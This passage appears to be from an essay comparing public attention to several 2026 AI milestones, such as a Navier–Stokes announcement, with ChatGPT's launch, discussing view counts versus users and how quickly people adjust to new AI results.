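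On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, someone posted a thread on X about the dangers of AI that received more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). A view can be a glance, and one person can account for several views, so the figure can't be compared directly with 100 million users. It does suggest that many more people were paying attention to AI that week than to fluid mechanics.

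On these measures, none of the four events clearly matched ChatGPT. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because a later system could not repeat ChatGPT's growth from nothing. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people had already talked to a capable machine. People can also adjust quickly to each new result. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who say to "wake me up" when AI does some further thing, and who name another once it has.
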